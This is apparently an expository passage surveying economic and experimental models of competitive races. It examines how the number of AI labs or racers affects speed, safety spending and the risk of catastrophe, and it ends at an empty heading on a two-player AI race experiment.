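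Adding the prize raises the hurdle. Suppose every lab has a business worth B, which a catastrophe would destroy, and the winner also gets a prize of Π. If N labs are level, each expects B + Π/N. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how decisive a month's lead is. As a fraction of what the lab expects to earn, the gain from saving a month is therefore

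r + κ(N − 1)/N² × Π/(B + Π/N)

But each lab's research causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard. It compares the whole of this gain with an Nth of the hazard, so the hurdle is N times as high:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Gan sets r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B. With three labs, a month's head start adds 1.7 percentage points to a lab's one-in-three chance of winning. That gain is worth 2.5 percent of the lab's expected earnings, and avoiding a month's discounting is worth another 0.25 percent. Multiplying the total by three gives a hurdle of about 0.083. Under a common rule, the hurdle would still be only 0.0025, because moving every lab's arrival date together doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

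The next table compares results for different numbers of labs. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, leaving at most 95 percent for research.

| Labs | Hurdle | Share spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

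The dilution effect is present here too. A month's head start adds 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning when there are two labs, 1.4 when there are four and 1.2 when there are five. But each lab's share of the hazard falls faster, from a half with two labs to a fifth with five, and its expected share of the prize also falls, so it has less to lose.

The prize and the divided hazard reinforce each other. If the prize didn't depend on speed, three labs would devote 0.33 percent of their computing power to research and run a 12 percent risk. If the prize depended on speed but each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, they would devote 3.1 percent and run a 33 percent risk. With both effects, they devote 50 percent and run a 75 percent risk. Because each lab ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates, it gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to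 every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

Dividing a given hazard among the labs is a strange assumption if taken literally. It means that when two labs become four, the research at each becomes half as dangerous at the same pace, even though the technology hasn't changed. Gan uses the assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, not to estimate the physical danger from an added lab.

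### When every lab brings its own hazard

Gan's alternative is to fix the hazard per lab at the level it has in the three-lab case. Each lab then counts a third of its original hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

The second term is three times the temptation to make a small push in Polborn's model, with κ in place of α and Π/B in place of π. The terms match because Gan's contest rule also follows from Gumbel-distributed luck, and because in both models a catastrophe deprives a racer of both its chance at the prize and what it would have kept after losing the race.

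Labs in Gan's model are more eager than Polborn allows, because the prize is worth three times what a loser keeps (π = 3). At π = 3, the incentive to make a small push is strongest with three racers, and Gan's contest term also peaks at three labs. The hurdle is 0.075 with two labs, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five, so five labs develop at the same pace as two.

But five labs run a much higher total risk than two, because five systems could fail instead of two. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives a total risk of about 4 percent with one lab, 56 percent with two, 75 percent with three, 83 percent with four and 87 percent with five.

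When hazards add up like this, going from two labs to five makes the industry safer only if dilution leads each lab to cut its own hazard by more than 60 percent. In Gan's example, adding a third lab speeds everyone up, and adding two more slows everyone down only slightly. Hazards also add up in Polborn's model when each racer has its own threshold, which is why ten racers are more dangerous than two in that case.

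### How much weight Gan's numbers can bear

The 75 percent risk with three labs is an assumption taken from a scenario in which three companies race at full speed. The scenario is by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. The model's own results are the risks for other numbers of labs, such as 53 percent with two and 81 percent with four.

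Other plausible inputs give quite different risks. If a lead were half as decisive, three labs would run a 49 percent risk, lower than the risk with two labs in the main case. If a lead were twice as decisive, the three labs would already be at the 95 percent limit on research, and a fourth lab couldn't make them go faster. The same is true if the takeoff period lasts 9 or 12 months at full speed and κ stays the same.

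Gan also sets the full-speed risk much lower, at 25 percent, and refits the rest of the model. The hurdle for three labs drops to 0.017, still about seven times what it would be under a common rule. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the model match labs spending half their computing power on research, because discounting and the divided hazard would already make them spend more. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

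The direction of the result is more robust than its size. As long as the hazard is divided among the labs, an extra lab always raises the hurdle. It also makes the labs develop faster if the value of a month keeps rising with research and they haven't reached the limit. Gan's evidence is weaker when each lab has its own hazard, because Gan calculated results for up to five labs but gave no general proof.

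### Splitting a fixed pool of money

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead keep the industry's total computing power fixed and divide it among more firms. They find that this shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

A simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the firms in an industry split $200 million equally. Each firm divides its money between speed and safety, and its chance of being first equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, as in the raffle. Every $1 million it spends on safety adds one percentage point to the chance that its AGI will be safe, but only the winner's safety matters. A firm gains 10 points if it is first with a safe AGI, and every firm loses 10 points in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

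Let w be a firm's budget and x the amount it spends on speed, both in millions of dollars. Moving another $1 million from safety to speed raises its chance of winning by (N − 1)/(N²x). Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth 10 points multiplied by the chance that its AGI is safe, (w − x)/100. The move also makes a catastrophe one percentage point more likely if the firm wins. This costs it 0.2 points in that case, because it would lose 10 points instead of gaining 10. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost gives

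x = w(N − 1)/(3N − 1)

| Firms | Budget per firm | Speed per firm | Safety per firm | Total for speed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100m | $20m | $80m | $40m | 20% |
| 3 | $67m | $17m | $50m | $50m | 50% |
| 5 | $40m | $11m | $29m | $57m | 71% |

Each firm spends less on speed as the field grows, but the industry spends more. Individual firms have much less left for safety.

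Most of the extra danger comes from dividing the money. If every firm had $100 million regardless of how many competed, the risk would rise much less, from 20 percent with two firms to 25 percent with three and 29 percent with five. It would still rise because only the winner's safety counts. Whether it is reasonable to assume a fixed pool depends on where a newcomer gets its resources. One that hires its rivals' researchers and outbids them for scarce chips leaves them with less for safety, while one that brings in new money and trains new staff may not.

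### Racing when winning is worse than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the market grows past a critical size, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but firms race anyway.

In the simplified race, the expected gain from getting there first falls to zero when there are three firms. With two firms, the first to get there has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 20 percent chance of losing 10, so its expected gain is 6 points. With three firms, the two chances are equal. With five, it has an expected loss of 4.3 points.

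Even so, none of the five would want to quit. If one did, the other four would still run a risk of about 71 percent, and the firm that left, with no chance at the prize, would expect to lose 7.1 points, compared with 6.6 if it stayed. Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would harm firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to build it.

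All five firms would be better off if none of them built AGI, since each would then lose nothing. The critical market size is therefore the point at which the dangerous race stops being profitable and every firm would pay to call it off.

In their model, the effect of extra resources on the risk of doom changes at the same critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk by letting them work on safety as well as speed, but above the critical size it raises the risk. The simplified race can't reproduce this, because a larger budget always makes its firms safer.

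*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the more extreme argument that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on firms' race to deploy AGI. In its model, every firm's payoff includes the same risk of catastrophe, so the risk cancels out when a firm compares deploying now with waiting.

This claim is too strong for racers that can make their own systems safer. If a catastrophe meant losing 100 points instead of 10 in the simplified race, five firms would each cut their spending on speed from $11 million to about $3 million, and the risk would fall from 71 to 63 percent. Fear of catastrophe makes the firms spend less on speed, but it can't make up for safety budgets that are too small.

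### Comparing the assumptions

Adding a rival makes a racer more careful only if it reduces the benefit of a small push by more than it reduces the expected cost. Even then, the race as a whole may become more dangerous if the racers' accident risks add up. In the table, the benefit is the racer's added chance of winning, and the cost is what the racer expects to lose from the added danger. The last row describes the simplified race, which only illustrates the argument by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

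| Model | Is the benefit diluted? | Is the cost diluted? | How do risks combine? | Danger as racers join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | Yes | Barely, if racers fear catastrophe much more than they value winning | Maximum | Falls after the second racer, if racers move in small steps |
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody's capability known | No | Yes, in proportion to 1/N | Winner only | Rises, unless the race is completely safe |
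| Gan, hazard divided among labs | Yes | Yes, and by more than the benefit | Sum of the labs' shares | Rises until labs reach the limit on research |
| Gan, hazard fixed per lab | Yes | Partly, because each lab expects less of the prize | Sum | Rises from one lab to five |
| Simplified race with a fixed pool | Yes | Yes, because a firm's safety matters only if it wins | Winner only | Rises, mostly because safety budgets shrink |

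## Models in which risk is a gamble on a higher score

A shared catastrophe can destroy a racer, but many gambles have much milder consequences when they fail. A firm that backs an unlikely research idea and fails has usually lost only the race, and against many rivals it would probably have lost anyway. When failure does little harm, extra rivals therefore tend to make racers take more risks, even if the risky choice gives a worse result on average.

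Suppose each rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest score wins. A racer can take a guaranteed score of 0.6 or a gamble that gives 1 with a 40 percent chance and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.4, but a score of 1 beats everybody, so it wins 40 percent of the time in a field of any size. The guaranteed score wins only if every rival falls below 0.6, which happens with probability 0.6^(N−1) in a field of N racers.

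| Racers | Sure score wins | Gamble wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 40% |
| 5 | 13% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 40% |

Extra rivals reduce the value of a decent score much more than the value of an outstanding one. Against one rival, raising a score by 0.01 adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, whatever the starting score. Against nine rivals, going from 0.6 to 0.61 adds less than a fifth of a point, while going from 0.99 to 1 adds almost nine points.

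The number of winners also matters. If the top two scores both win, the sure score succeeds 48 percent of the time with five racers, and the gamble is better only with six or more. In a 2004 model by Gaba and colleagues, as Fang and colleagues describe it, racers can choose only symmetric gambles. They take as much risk as possible if fewer than half of them can win, and none if more than half can. An extra rival makes no difference unless it moves the share of winners across one half. Fang and colleagues also allow lopsided gambles, which removes this sudden switch. In their model, racers gamble more as the field grows, even if the number of winners grows in proportion, as when a race goes from two racers and one winner to twenty racers and ten winners. Their experiment didn't detect that effect.

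### Working faster and making more mistakes

Racers can also gamble by hurrying. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, give the example of a lawyer who works 80 to 100 hours a week to become a partner, then sends confidential information to the wrong client and sets back their own promotion. In their model, a racer's score is

y = p + s − m

where p is its starting position, s is its speed and m is the number of points it loses through mistakes. The highest score wins. Mistakes follow an exponential distribution, so small losses are common and large ones are rare. Each extra point of speed raises the best possible score by one point and the average loss from mistakes by one point. The average score stays the same, so speed is purely a choice of risk. Each racer also has a preferred speed, and going faster or slower than that is costly.

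Hurrying can help because it improves the typical result. One more point of speed raises the median loss from mistakes by only 0.7 points, so the median score rises by 0.3 points. Rare, very large mistakes bring the average score back down, but a racer that loses badly is no worse off than one that loses narrowly.

Suppose identical racers start level, work at the same speed and lose an average of 100 points to mistakes. With two racers, one more point of speed would raise a racer's chance of winning by 0.5 percentage points if its mistakes stayed the same. The extra mistakes that come with the speed subtract 0.25 percentage points, leaving a gain of 0.25. With ten racers, the speed adds 0.9 percentage points and the mistakes subtract 0.09, leaving a gain of 0.81. A little more speed is worth more against nine rivals because the best of them has probably made hardly any mistakes. The extra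 mistakes matter less because they can only make a racer lose a race it would otherwise have won, and it wins just one race in ten.

In the formula that Gürtler and colleagues derive, the marginal benefit of speed for level racers is

vλ((N − 1)/N)²

where v is the prize and 1/λ is the average loss from mistakes. This rises with every new racer, whereas the return on effort in the raffle, (N − 1)/N², falls after the second.

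### Leaders and followers

Gürtler and colleagues also let racers start unequally, with a gap between a leading group and a trailing group. In the equilibrium they describe, everyone in a group chooses the same speed. Trailing racers always go faster than they would prefer, because they have little to lose. Leaders may go faster or slower than they would prefer. The next table gives the effects of changing the gap or the size of either group.

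| Change | Trailing racers | Leading racers |
|---|---|---|
| Wider gap | Slow down | Slow down, if the gap is small |
| More trailing racers | Speed up | Speed up, if the gap is small |
| More leading racers | Speed up, if the gap is small | Speed up, if the gap is small |

All these results require the penalty for leaving the preferred speed to rise steeply. Every racer therefore stays close to its preferred speed, so the model covers only small changes in risk, not the large ones that can overturn Polborn's result.

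The requirement that the gap be small can be hard to meet. A trailing racer wins only if every leader loses more than the gap through mistakes. If the average loss from mistakes is 100 points and the gap is also 100, a single leader loses more than the gap 37 percent of the time, but three leaders all do so only 5 percent of the time. Adding leaders can therefore leave a trailing racer with little chance of winning. When all speeds are nearly equal, the formula implies that adding a second leader to a race between one leader and one follower speeds up the follower only if the gap is below about 58 points. If one more leader joined a field of ten, the gap would have to be below about 2 points.

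The same formulas show that a lone leader plays safe, going slower than its preferred speed, if it leads one follower by more than 50 points or nine followers by more than 90. Extra followers increase the lead it needs before it plays safe, but followers who are very far behind hardly affect it, since it would have to make an enormous mistake to lose to them. The number of competitors is therefore a poor predictor of risk-taking unless they are close enough to win. Gürtler and colleagues test the effects of both the number of rivals and their distance with data on biathletes, who may miss more targets if they ski too fast before shooting.

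### Choosing effort as well as risk

In earlier models, racers had a reason to gamble even when there were few of them. In Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), two identical racers choose how much their results depend on luck and then how hard to work. Both rely heavily on luck and work little. More luck makes effort less likely to decide the race, so both can work less while each still wins half the time. To discourage this, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the racer with the most moderate result.

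This reasoning depends on the racers knowing they are equal. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that two overconfident racers may take less risk than rational ones, because each thinks it is the favourite and so doesn't want luck to decide the race.

*Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) extends the analysis to more than two identical racers and assumes that taking risks is costly. A prize for the winner alone still encourages risk-taking. Adding a penalty for coming last lets an organiser discourage gambling without weakening the incentive to work. Fang and colleagues show that the opposite policy, moving money from the winner to the worst performer, can increase gambling because it reduces the loss from failing. A bailout for failed firms could have the same effect.

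Hvide's prediction of heavy gambling and low effort seems wrong for research and finance, where people often both gamble and work hard. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) explains the difference by limiting how badly a racer can do. In the model, a racer's effort, x, sets its average score. The racer can then take any fair gamble around that average, as long as its score can't fall below zero.

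In equilibrium, racers spread their scores so that the chance of winning is proportional to the score, up to N times the average. Further gambling then gains a racer nothing, but one more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by 1/(Nx). With a prize of 1 and an effort cost of c(x), the racer stops where this equals the cost of another unit, c′(x), which gives

x·c′(x) = 1/N

When each unit of effort costs more than the last, the left side rises with x, so each racer works less as rivals join. The table applies these formulas to a $100 prize and an effort cost of x²/100 dollars.

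| Racers | Effort, which is also the average score | Median score | Highest possible score | Winner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 3 | 41 | 31 | 122 | 73 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 158 | 88 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.4 | 224 | 118 |

With ten racers, each puts in less than half as much effort as with two, and half of all scores are almost zero. Yet the winner's average score is about three-quarters higher than with two, because the extra gambling raises the best score by more than the reduced effort lowers it.

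A sponsor who needs only one excellent design might welcome this. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in a later version of their paper, note that entrants took very different risks in the Rainhill Trials, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive. *Cycloped* was fairly predictable because a horse powered it, while *Novelty* had a new design that might have been extremely powerful but could also fail spectacularly. The winner was *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations. They also prove that, for a wide range of effort costs, an organiser gets the most effort by giving the whole prize to the winner. In Fang and colleagues' model, this also encourages the most gambling, so an organiser who dislikes variable results may have to accept less effort.

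Another problem for an organiser who wants to identify the most able competitor is that the winner may have won by luck. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) argues that even an organiser who cares only about merit may therefore prefer less competition.

### When failure costs more than the race

In *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) analyse a simple game and test it on people. Each player has 100 boxes and decides how many to open. Every box adds a point, except one that contains a red chip. A player who opens that box loses all their points and pays a fine of 5 percent of the prize.

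If the winner is drawn by raffle, with each point counting as a ticket, the theory predicts that each player will open 25 boxes in a game with two players, 31 with three and 39 with ten. If the highest score always wins, players in equilibrium randomize how many boxes they open, and the average rises from 45 with two players to about 62 with ten.

Polborn also uses the raffle's rule, but in his model extra rivals discourage small increases in risk. The models differ mainly in what a racer loses by failing. In the box game, a player who fails loses a chance of winning that shrinks as players join, plus a small fine. The result changes if the fine is as large as the prize. By a calculation that isn't in the paper, players under the raffle's rule would then open 13 boxes with two players, 14 with three, 12 with five and 8 with ten. The fine doesn't shrink as the field grows, so beyond three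 players the dilution effect makes players more careful.

In technology development, gambling makes the most sense when failure does little harm beyond losing the race. An AI company might put most of its computing power into an untested training method, knowing that failure would only leave it behind its rivals. A rushed release is similar if its faults mainly drive away the company's own customers. In both cases, more rivals would probably encourage the company to take the risk.

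Whether a racer's gambling is good for anyone else depends on the job. Gürtler and colleagues borrow a distinction from Baron and Kreps (1999) between "star" jobs, where a great success is worth many failures, and "guardian" jobs, where a failure is disastrous and a good performance is only slightly better than an average one. Competition encourages gambling in both kinds of job. Exploratory research resembles a star job, while deciding whether a dangerous system is safe to release is closer to a guardian job.

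Outsiders may also bear some of the harm. In another of Gürtler and colleagues' examples, a hospital threatened with closure talks patients into unnecessary treatment, and one of them suffers complications during surgery. The hospital pays compensation and becomes more likely to close, but the model includes only the hospital's loss, not the patient's injury. A company that rushes out a faulty product can likewise harm people it never has to compensate.

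A shared catastrophe changes the racer's calculation. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a 40 percent chance of 1, suppose that winning is worth 10 points to the racer, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the sure option carries no danger. If every failed gamble caused a catastrophe, the gamble would be worth 4 − 60 = −56 points. The sure option is never worth less than zero, so the gamble would not be worthwhile against any number of rivals.

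But most failures of a risky technology might be harmless. If only one failed gamble in 20 caused a catastrophe, the gamble would be worth 4 − 3 = 1 point. The sure option is worth 6 points against one rival, 1.3 against four and 0.8 against five, so the gamble becomes the better choice once a racer has five rivals, even though it carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. The same switch happens at some number of rivals whenever fewer than one failure in 15 is catastrophic. Adding competitors can therefore encourage a gamble that endangers everyone, as long as the danger is small enough that the gamble is worth more than zero points to the racer.

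## Experiments with people and language models

Contest theory usually assumes that racers work out their best move, but people in experiments often don't, and their mistakes tend to be larger when they face more rivals. This matters for the dilution effect because racers have to notice that a risk is no longer worth taking before they stop taking it.

### Spending in raffles of different sizes

In a typical laboratory raffle, each participant receives some money, spends as much of it as they like on tickets and keeps the rest. In most such experiments, people spend more than they would in equilibrium. In *Varying the Intensity of Competition in a Multiple Prize Rent Seeking Experiment*, for example, Anderson and Freeborn varied how much a person's odds depended on what others spent, and people still spent more than the equilibrium amount.

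Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, varied the number of players, their costs and whether they paid an entry fee. Total spending rose with the number of competitors, as the theory predicts, although far fewer people took part than predicted. Average spending per person generally fell with more opponents, but it was higher in five-player contests than in those with two or four players.

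In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) had people play repeated raffles in groups of two, four or nine, and nobody played in more than one group size. Each person received 1,200 tokens per raffle, and the prize was always 1,000 tokens. In equilibrium, each person would spend 250 tokens in a group of two, 188 in a group of four and 99 in a group of nine.

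Instead, average spending hardly changed with group size. The nine-player groups together spent almost three times the value of the prize, whereas the theory predicted a total of 889 tokens. On average, each member spent more than 300 tokens and won 111, and would have done better to buy nothing.

Two earlier experiments that Lim and colleagues describe did find the predicted fall. Sheremeta (2011) compared four people competing for one prize with two separate pairs, each competing for a prize half as large. People spent a smaller share of the prize in the group of four. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) let people decide whether to enter and found that individuals generally spent less when more had entered. The dilution effect therefore appears in some experiments, but it is unreliable.

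Lim and colleagues explain their result with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. Somebody who chose at random would spend 600 tokens on average, however many rivals they had, so random errors pull average spending up toward 600. Errors raise the average more in large groups, where the best choice is close to zero. A person whose best choice is 99 tokens can spend at most 99 too few, but up to 1,101 too many.

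People in larger groups also made noisier decisions and learned less from experience. When people in small groups changed their spending, they tended to move toward a more profitable amount, while people in large groups were as likely to move away from one as toward one. One possible reason is that a member of a nine-player group wins only about one contest in nine, so it is hard to tell from a single result whether a purchase was sensible.

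Spending also varied more from person to person in larger groups. In a raffle this mostly wastes money, but it would matter more in Polborn's model, where the most reckless racer determines the danger for everybody. Suppose each racer's recklessness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The highest choice then averages 67 with two racers and 90 with nine, so the larger group is more dangerous even though the average recklessness is 50 in both.

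Companies may make fewer mistakes than people in a laboratory, since they have more at stake and can pay for advice. But they get less practice, because a developer may face a decision about a particular dangerous system only once, while a participant in these experiments plays the same contest many times.

The effect of adding rivals may also depend on the kind of luck in a contest, as Ryvkin and Drugov's theory implies. List, van Soest and colleagues, in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, similarly conclude from their own model that effort rises with the number of contestants when very good luck is common and falls when it is rare. They tested this in a laboratory, where they could choose the distribution of luck, and found that the theory explained a fair amount of what people did.

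### Opening boxes

*The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests* tests whether people gamble more in larger groups, which spending experiments can't show. It uses the box game described earlier, in which opening more boxes brings more points but a greater chance of finding the red chip. Finding the chip destroys all the points and brings a fine.

The analysis covers 178 people, in 41 pairs and 12 groups of eight. The experimenters lost another four groups of eight to a programming error. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, and players didn't see how many boxes the others had opened. Some groups used the raffle's rule, under which each point was a ticket, while in others the highest score always won.

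| Rule | Players | Boxes predicted | Boxes opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| Raffle | 8 | 38 | 35 |
| Highest score wins | 2 | 45 | 38 |
| Highest score wins | 8 | 61 | 51 |

When the highest score won, people in groups of eight opened about 13 more boxes than people in pairs, close to the predicted difference of 16. In the raffle, group size made no detectable difference. The experiment had an 86 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 boxes to 40, so it would probably have detected an effect of the predicted size. Pairs in the raffle were already opening 11 boxes too many, which left little room for an increase.

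Extra rivals therefore led people to take more risk only when a small lead was enough to win. But only six groups of eight played under each rule, and some groups may have learned to hold back together. When the highest score won, people took more risk in the final three rounds, as expected if an unspoken truce were breaking down. People also opened about two more boxes in the round after drawing the red chip, which suggests that a recent failure didn't make them more careful.

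The fine was a twentieth of the prize, and players who drew the red chip harmed only themselves. The experiment can't show how people would behave if the loss from failing were larger than the gain from winning, which is when the dilution effect should make larger groups more careful.

### The N-effect

In all these contests, an extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning. Garcia and Tor tested whether people try less hard in a larger field even when that chance stays the same. In their quiz experiment, the fastest 20 percent won $5 whether the pool was 10 people or 100.

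Seventy-four University of Michigan students, found studying alone in libraries, answered eight easy questions as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Those who believed they were competing in a pool of 10 took an average of 29.0 seconds, while those who believed the pool was 100 took 33.2. Garcia and Tor call this the N-effect. Noise or crowding can't explain the difference, because nobody else was taking the quiz beside them. But the sample was small, and a difference this large would arise by chance almost one time in twenty.

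Standard contest theory doesn't predict this result. Extending the earlier formula for the return on effort to contests with several winners shows that, with raffle-like luck, a little extra effort is worth about 5 percent more in a pool of 100 with 20 winners than in a pool of 10 with two. The time needed to win is easier to predict in a large pool, so a little extra speed is slightly more likely to matter. This calculation, which isn't in Garcia and Tor's paper, suggests that the N-effect has a psychological cause.

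Their explanation is social comparison. People compete partly because they compare themselves with particular rivals, which is easy in a small group and almost meaningless in a crowd. Three surveys of students support this explanation.

In one experiment, 47 students imagined a five-kilometre run in which everyone who finished in the top 10% would win $1,000. They rated how hard they would run on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.4 with 50 runners and 4.9 with 500. The difference was clear only among students whose questionnaire answers indicated that they often compare themselves with others.

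In another survey, students imagined waiting for an interview at a company that would hire a fifth of the candidates, and seeing another candidate come out. Students felt less competitive toward that person as the total number of candidates rose from 10 to 100, and a separate group felt less inclined to compare themselves with them.

The last survey asked 50 students to imagine a contest to add the most Facebook friends in a week, with $100 for each person in the top fifth. Average motivation was 4.1 out of 7 in a pool of 10 and 2.0 in a pool of 10,000. Students also thought it would be harder to win in the larger pool, although the proportion of winners was the same. A statistical analysis suggested that reduced social comparison explained the drop in motivation better than this belief did. But the students were predicting how they would feel, which may differ from what they would do.

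Garcia and Tor also found that average scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam, were lower in 2005 in US states where more people took it at each venue. Across the 50 states, the correlation was −0.68, which weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for income, school funding, the proportion of students taking the test and several other differences between states. They found a similar pattern among 1,383 Michigan undergraduates who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of reasoning problems, in 22 sessions. The correlation between a session's attendance and its average score was −0.56.

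This is weaker evidence than the quiz, because nobody assigned test-takers to large or small venues at random. Garcia and Tor acknowledge that crowded venues may be more distracting, though SAT centres usually divide people among many classrooms. An SAT candidate also competes for university places with students across the country, so the number of people at the venue is a poor measure of the number of rivals.

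If the N-effect applies to companies, it would strengthen the dilution effect, since executives would care less about beating any one rival in a crowded industry. But the smallest pool in the studies had 10 people, so the studies don't show whether adding a third competitor would make a two-way race less intense. Garcia and Tor also don't expect the effect to be the same in every setting, since people may see rivals at a poker table differently from rivals in a marathon. The leaders of a few AI companies, who know one another by name, are probably more like the poker players.

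### Why large groups miss the best equilibrium

Polborn's claim that extra racers reduce the danger applies to the best equilibrium, but his model has many others, including one in which every racer removes all restrictions. The most relevant evidence about which equilibrium real racers would reach comes from minimum-effort games, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

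The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known version in 1990. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in their group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Any number that everybody chose was an equilibrium, because a person who went higher alone lost 10 cents per step, and a person who went lower alone saved 10 cents per step but lost 20 by lowering the minimum.

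Groups of 14 to 16 people did badly. Many members began with high numbers, but somebody always chose a low one. The others then lowered their choices to avoid paying for effort that earned them nothing, and within a few rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. Suppose a person expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others do the same but only 10 cents if anyone chooses 1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50 percent. In a pair, the partner must therefore be at least 50 percent likely to choose 7, while in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be at least 95 percent likely to do so.

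Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that some large groups stayed well coordinated if they began as pairs, added members slowly, and newcomers could see what the group had done before. Coordination collapsed in groups that began with 12 members. An industry that grows from a few careful firms might therefore do better than one in which many firms start at once.

These results weaken Polborn's conclusion because he compares the best that two racers can do with the best that ten can do. As the earlier example showed, even occasional failures to coordinate could cancel the larger group's advantage.

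However, caution may be easier to sustain in Polborn's race than in the minimum-effort game. A racer greatly increases its own risk of catastrophe if it removes its restrictions while everyone else keeps theirs. If it stays careful while another racer doesn't, it gives up only its chance at a prize it values much less than survival.

Suppose that in the linear example from Polborn's model, α = 3, π = 0.1, maximum recklessness carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and each racer can choose only that maximum or the level in the best equilibrium. By a calculation that isn't in his paper, a racer with one rival would choose the maximum only if it thought the rival was at least 95 percent likely to do the same. With ten racers, the threshold falls to 32 percent for each rival. Caution is still harder to sustain in the larger group, but a little distrust doesn't destroy it, whereas it does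 in a minimum-effort game with 15 people.

A gradual drift toward more risk may be a bigger danger than sudden panic. If one racer in Polborn's model takes slightly too much risk by mistake, the others can catch up without adding to the risk, and then none of them gains by going back alone. Each mistake can therefore raise the level of risk permanently, and a group of ten has more people who can make one.

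### An evolutionary model of the AI race

Several recent experiments use a game designed to resemble AI development. The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulated a population of developers instead of studying people. In each round, a developer can act safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster (by 50 percent in the paper's main examples). Developers share a small profit in every round, and the fastest wins a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned.

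Each simulated developer follows one of three simple strategies rather than calculating its best move. It is always safe, always unsafe, or safe until another developer is unsafe. Occasionally one developer copies another's strategy, with higher earners more likely to be copied, so strategies that earn more tend to spread.

When the final prize is much larger than the profits along the way, unsafe play can spread even though developers would earn more on average if they were all safe. Let s be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, and let p be the chance that a developer who is always unsafe suffers a setback. Developers as a group do better with safety if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when s = 1.5. But safety is likely to spread only if p is above

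1 − 1/(N·H·s)

where N is the number of developers in each race and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The table applies this formula with s = 1.5.

| Developers in each race | Setback risk needed for safety to spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

If unsafe developers had an 85 percent chance of losing everything, safety would spread in races between two developers but not in races between three. In a race of N developers, a safe one can win only if all its rivals are also safe, and it then gets 1/N of the prize. An unsafe developer with only safe rivals takes the whole prize, however many rivals it has. Han and colleagues note that a larger group is also more likely to include an unsafe developer, which will beat all the safe ones.

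The dilution effect doesn't help here because developers can't take just slightly more risk. They can only choose between staying safe and making a leap that beats every safe rival. Adding safe rivals shrinks a safe developer's share but not the prize for making the leap.

In the main version, a setback also harms only the developer that has it. Han and colleagues examine another version in which safe developers lose some or all of their earnings when an unsafe rival has a disaster. The thresholds in the table stay the same, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a racer that loses the contest can still die.

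In a long race, by contrast, where profits along the way matter more than the final prize, safe behavior tends to spread, sometimes even when developers would earn more by taking risks. Larger groups widen the range of conditions in which this happens. The model compares outcomes only by developers' average earnings, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

### People in a two-player AI race

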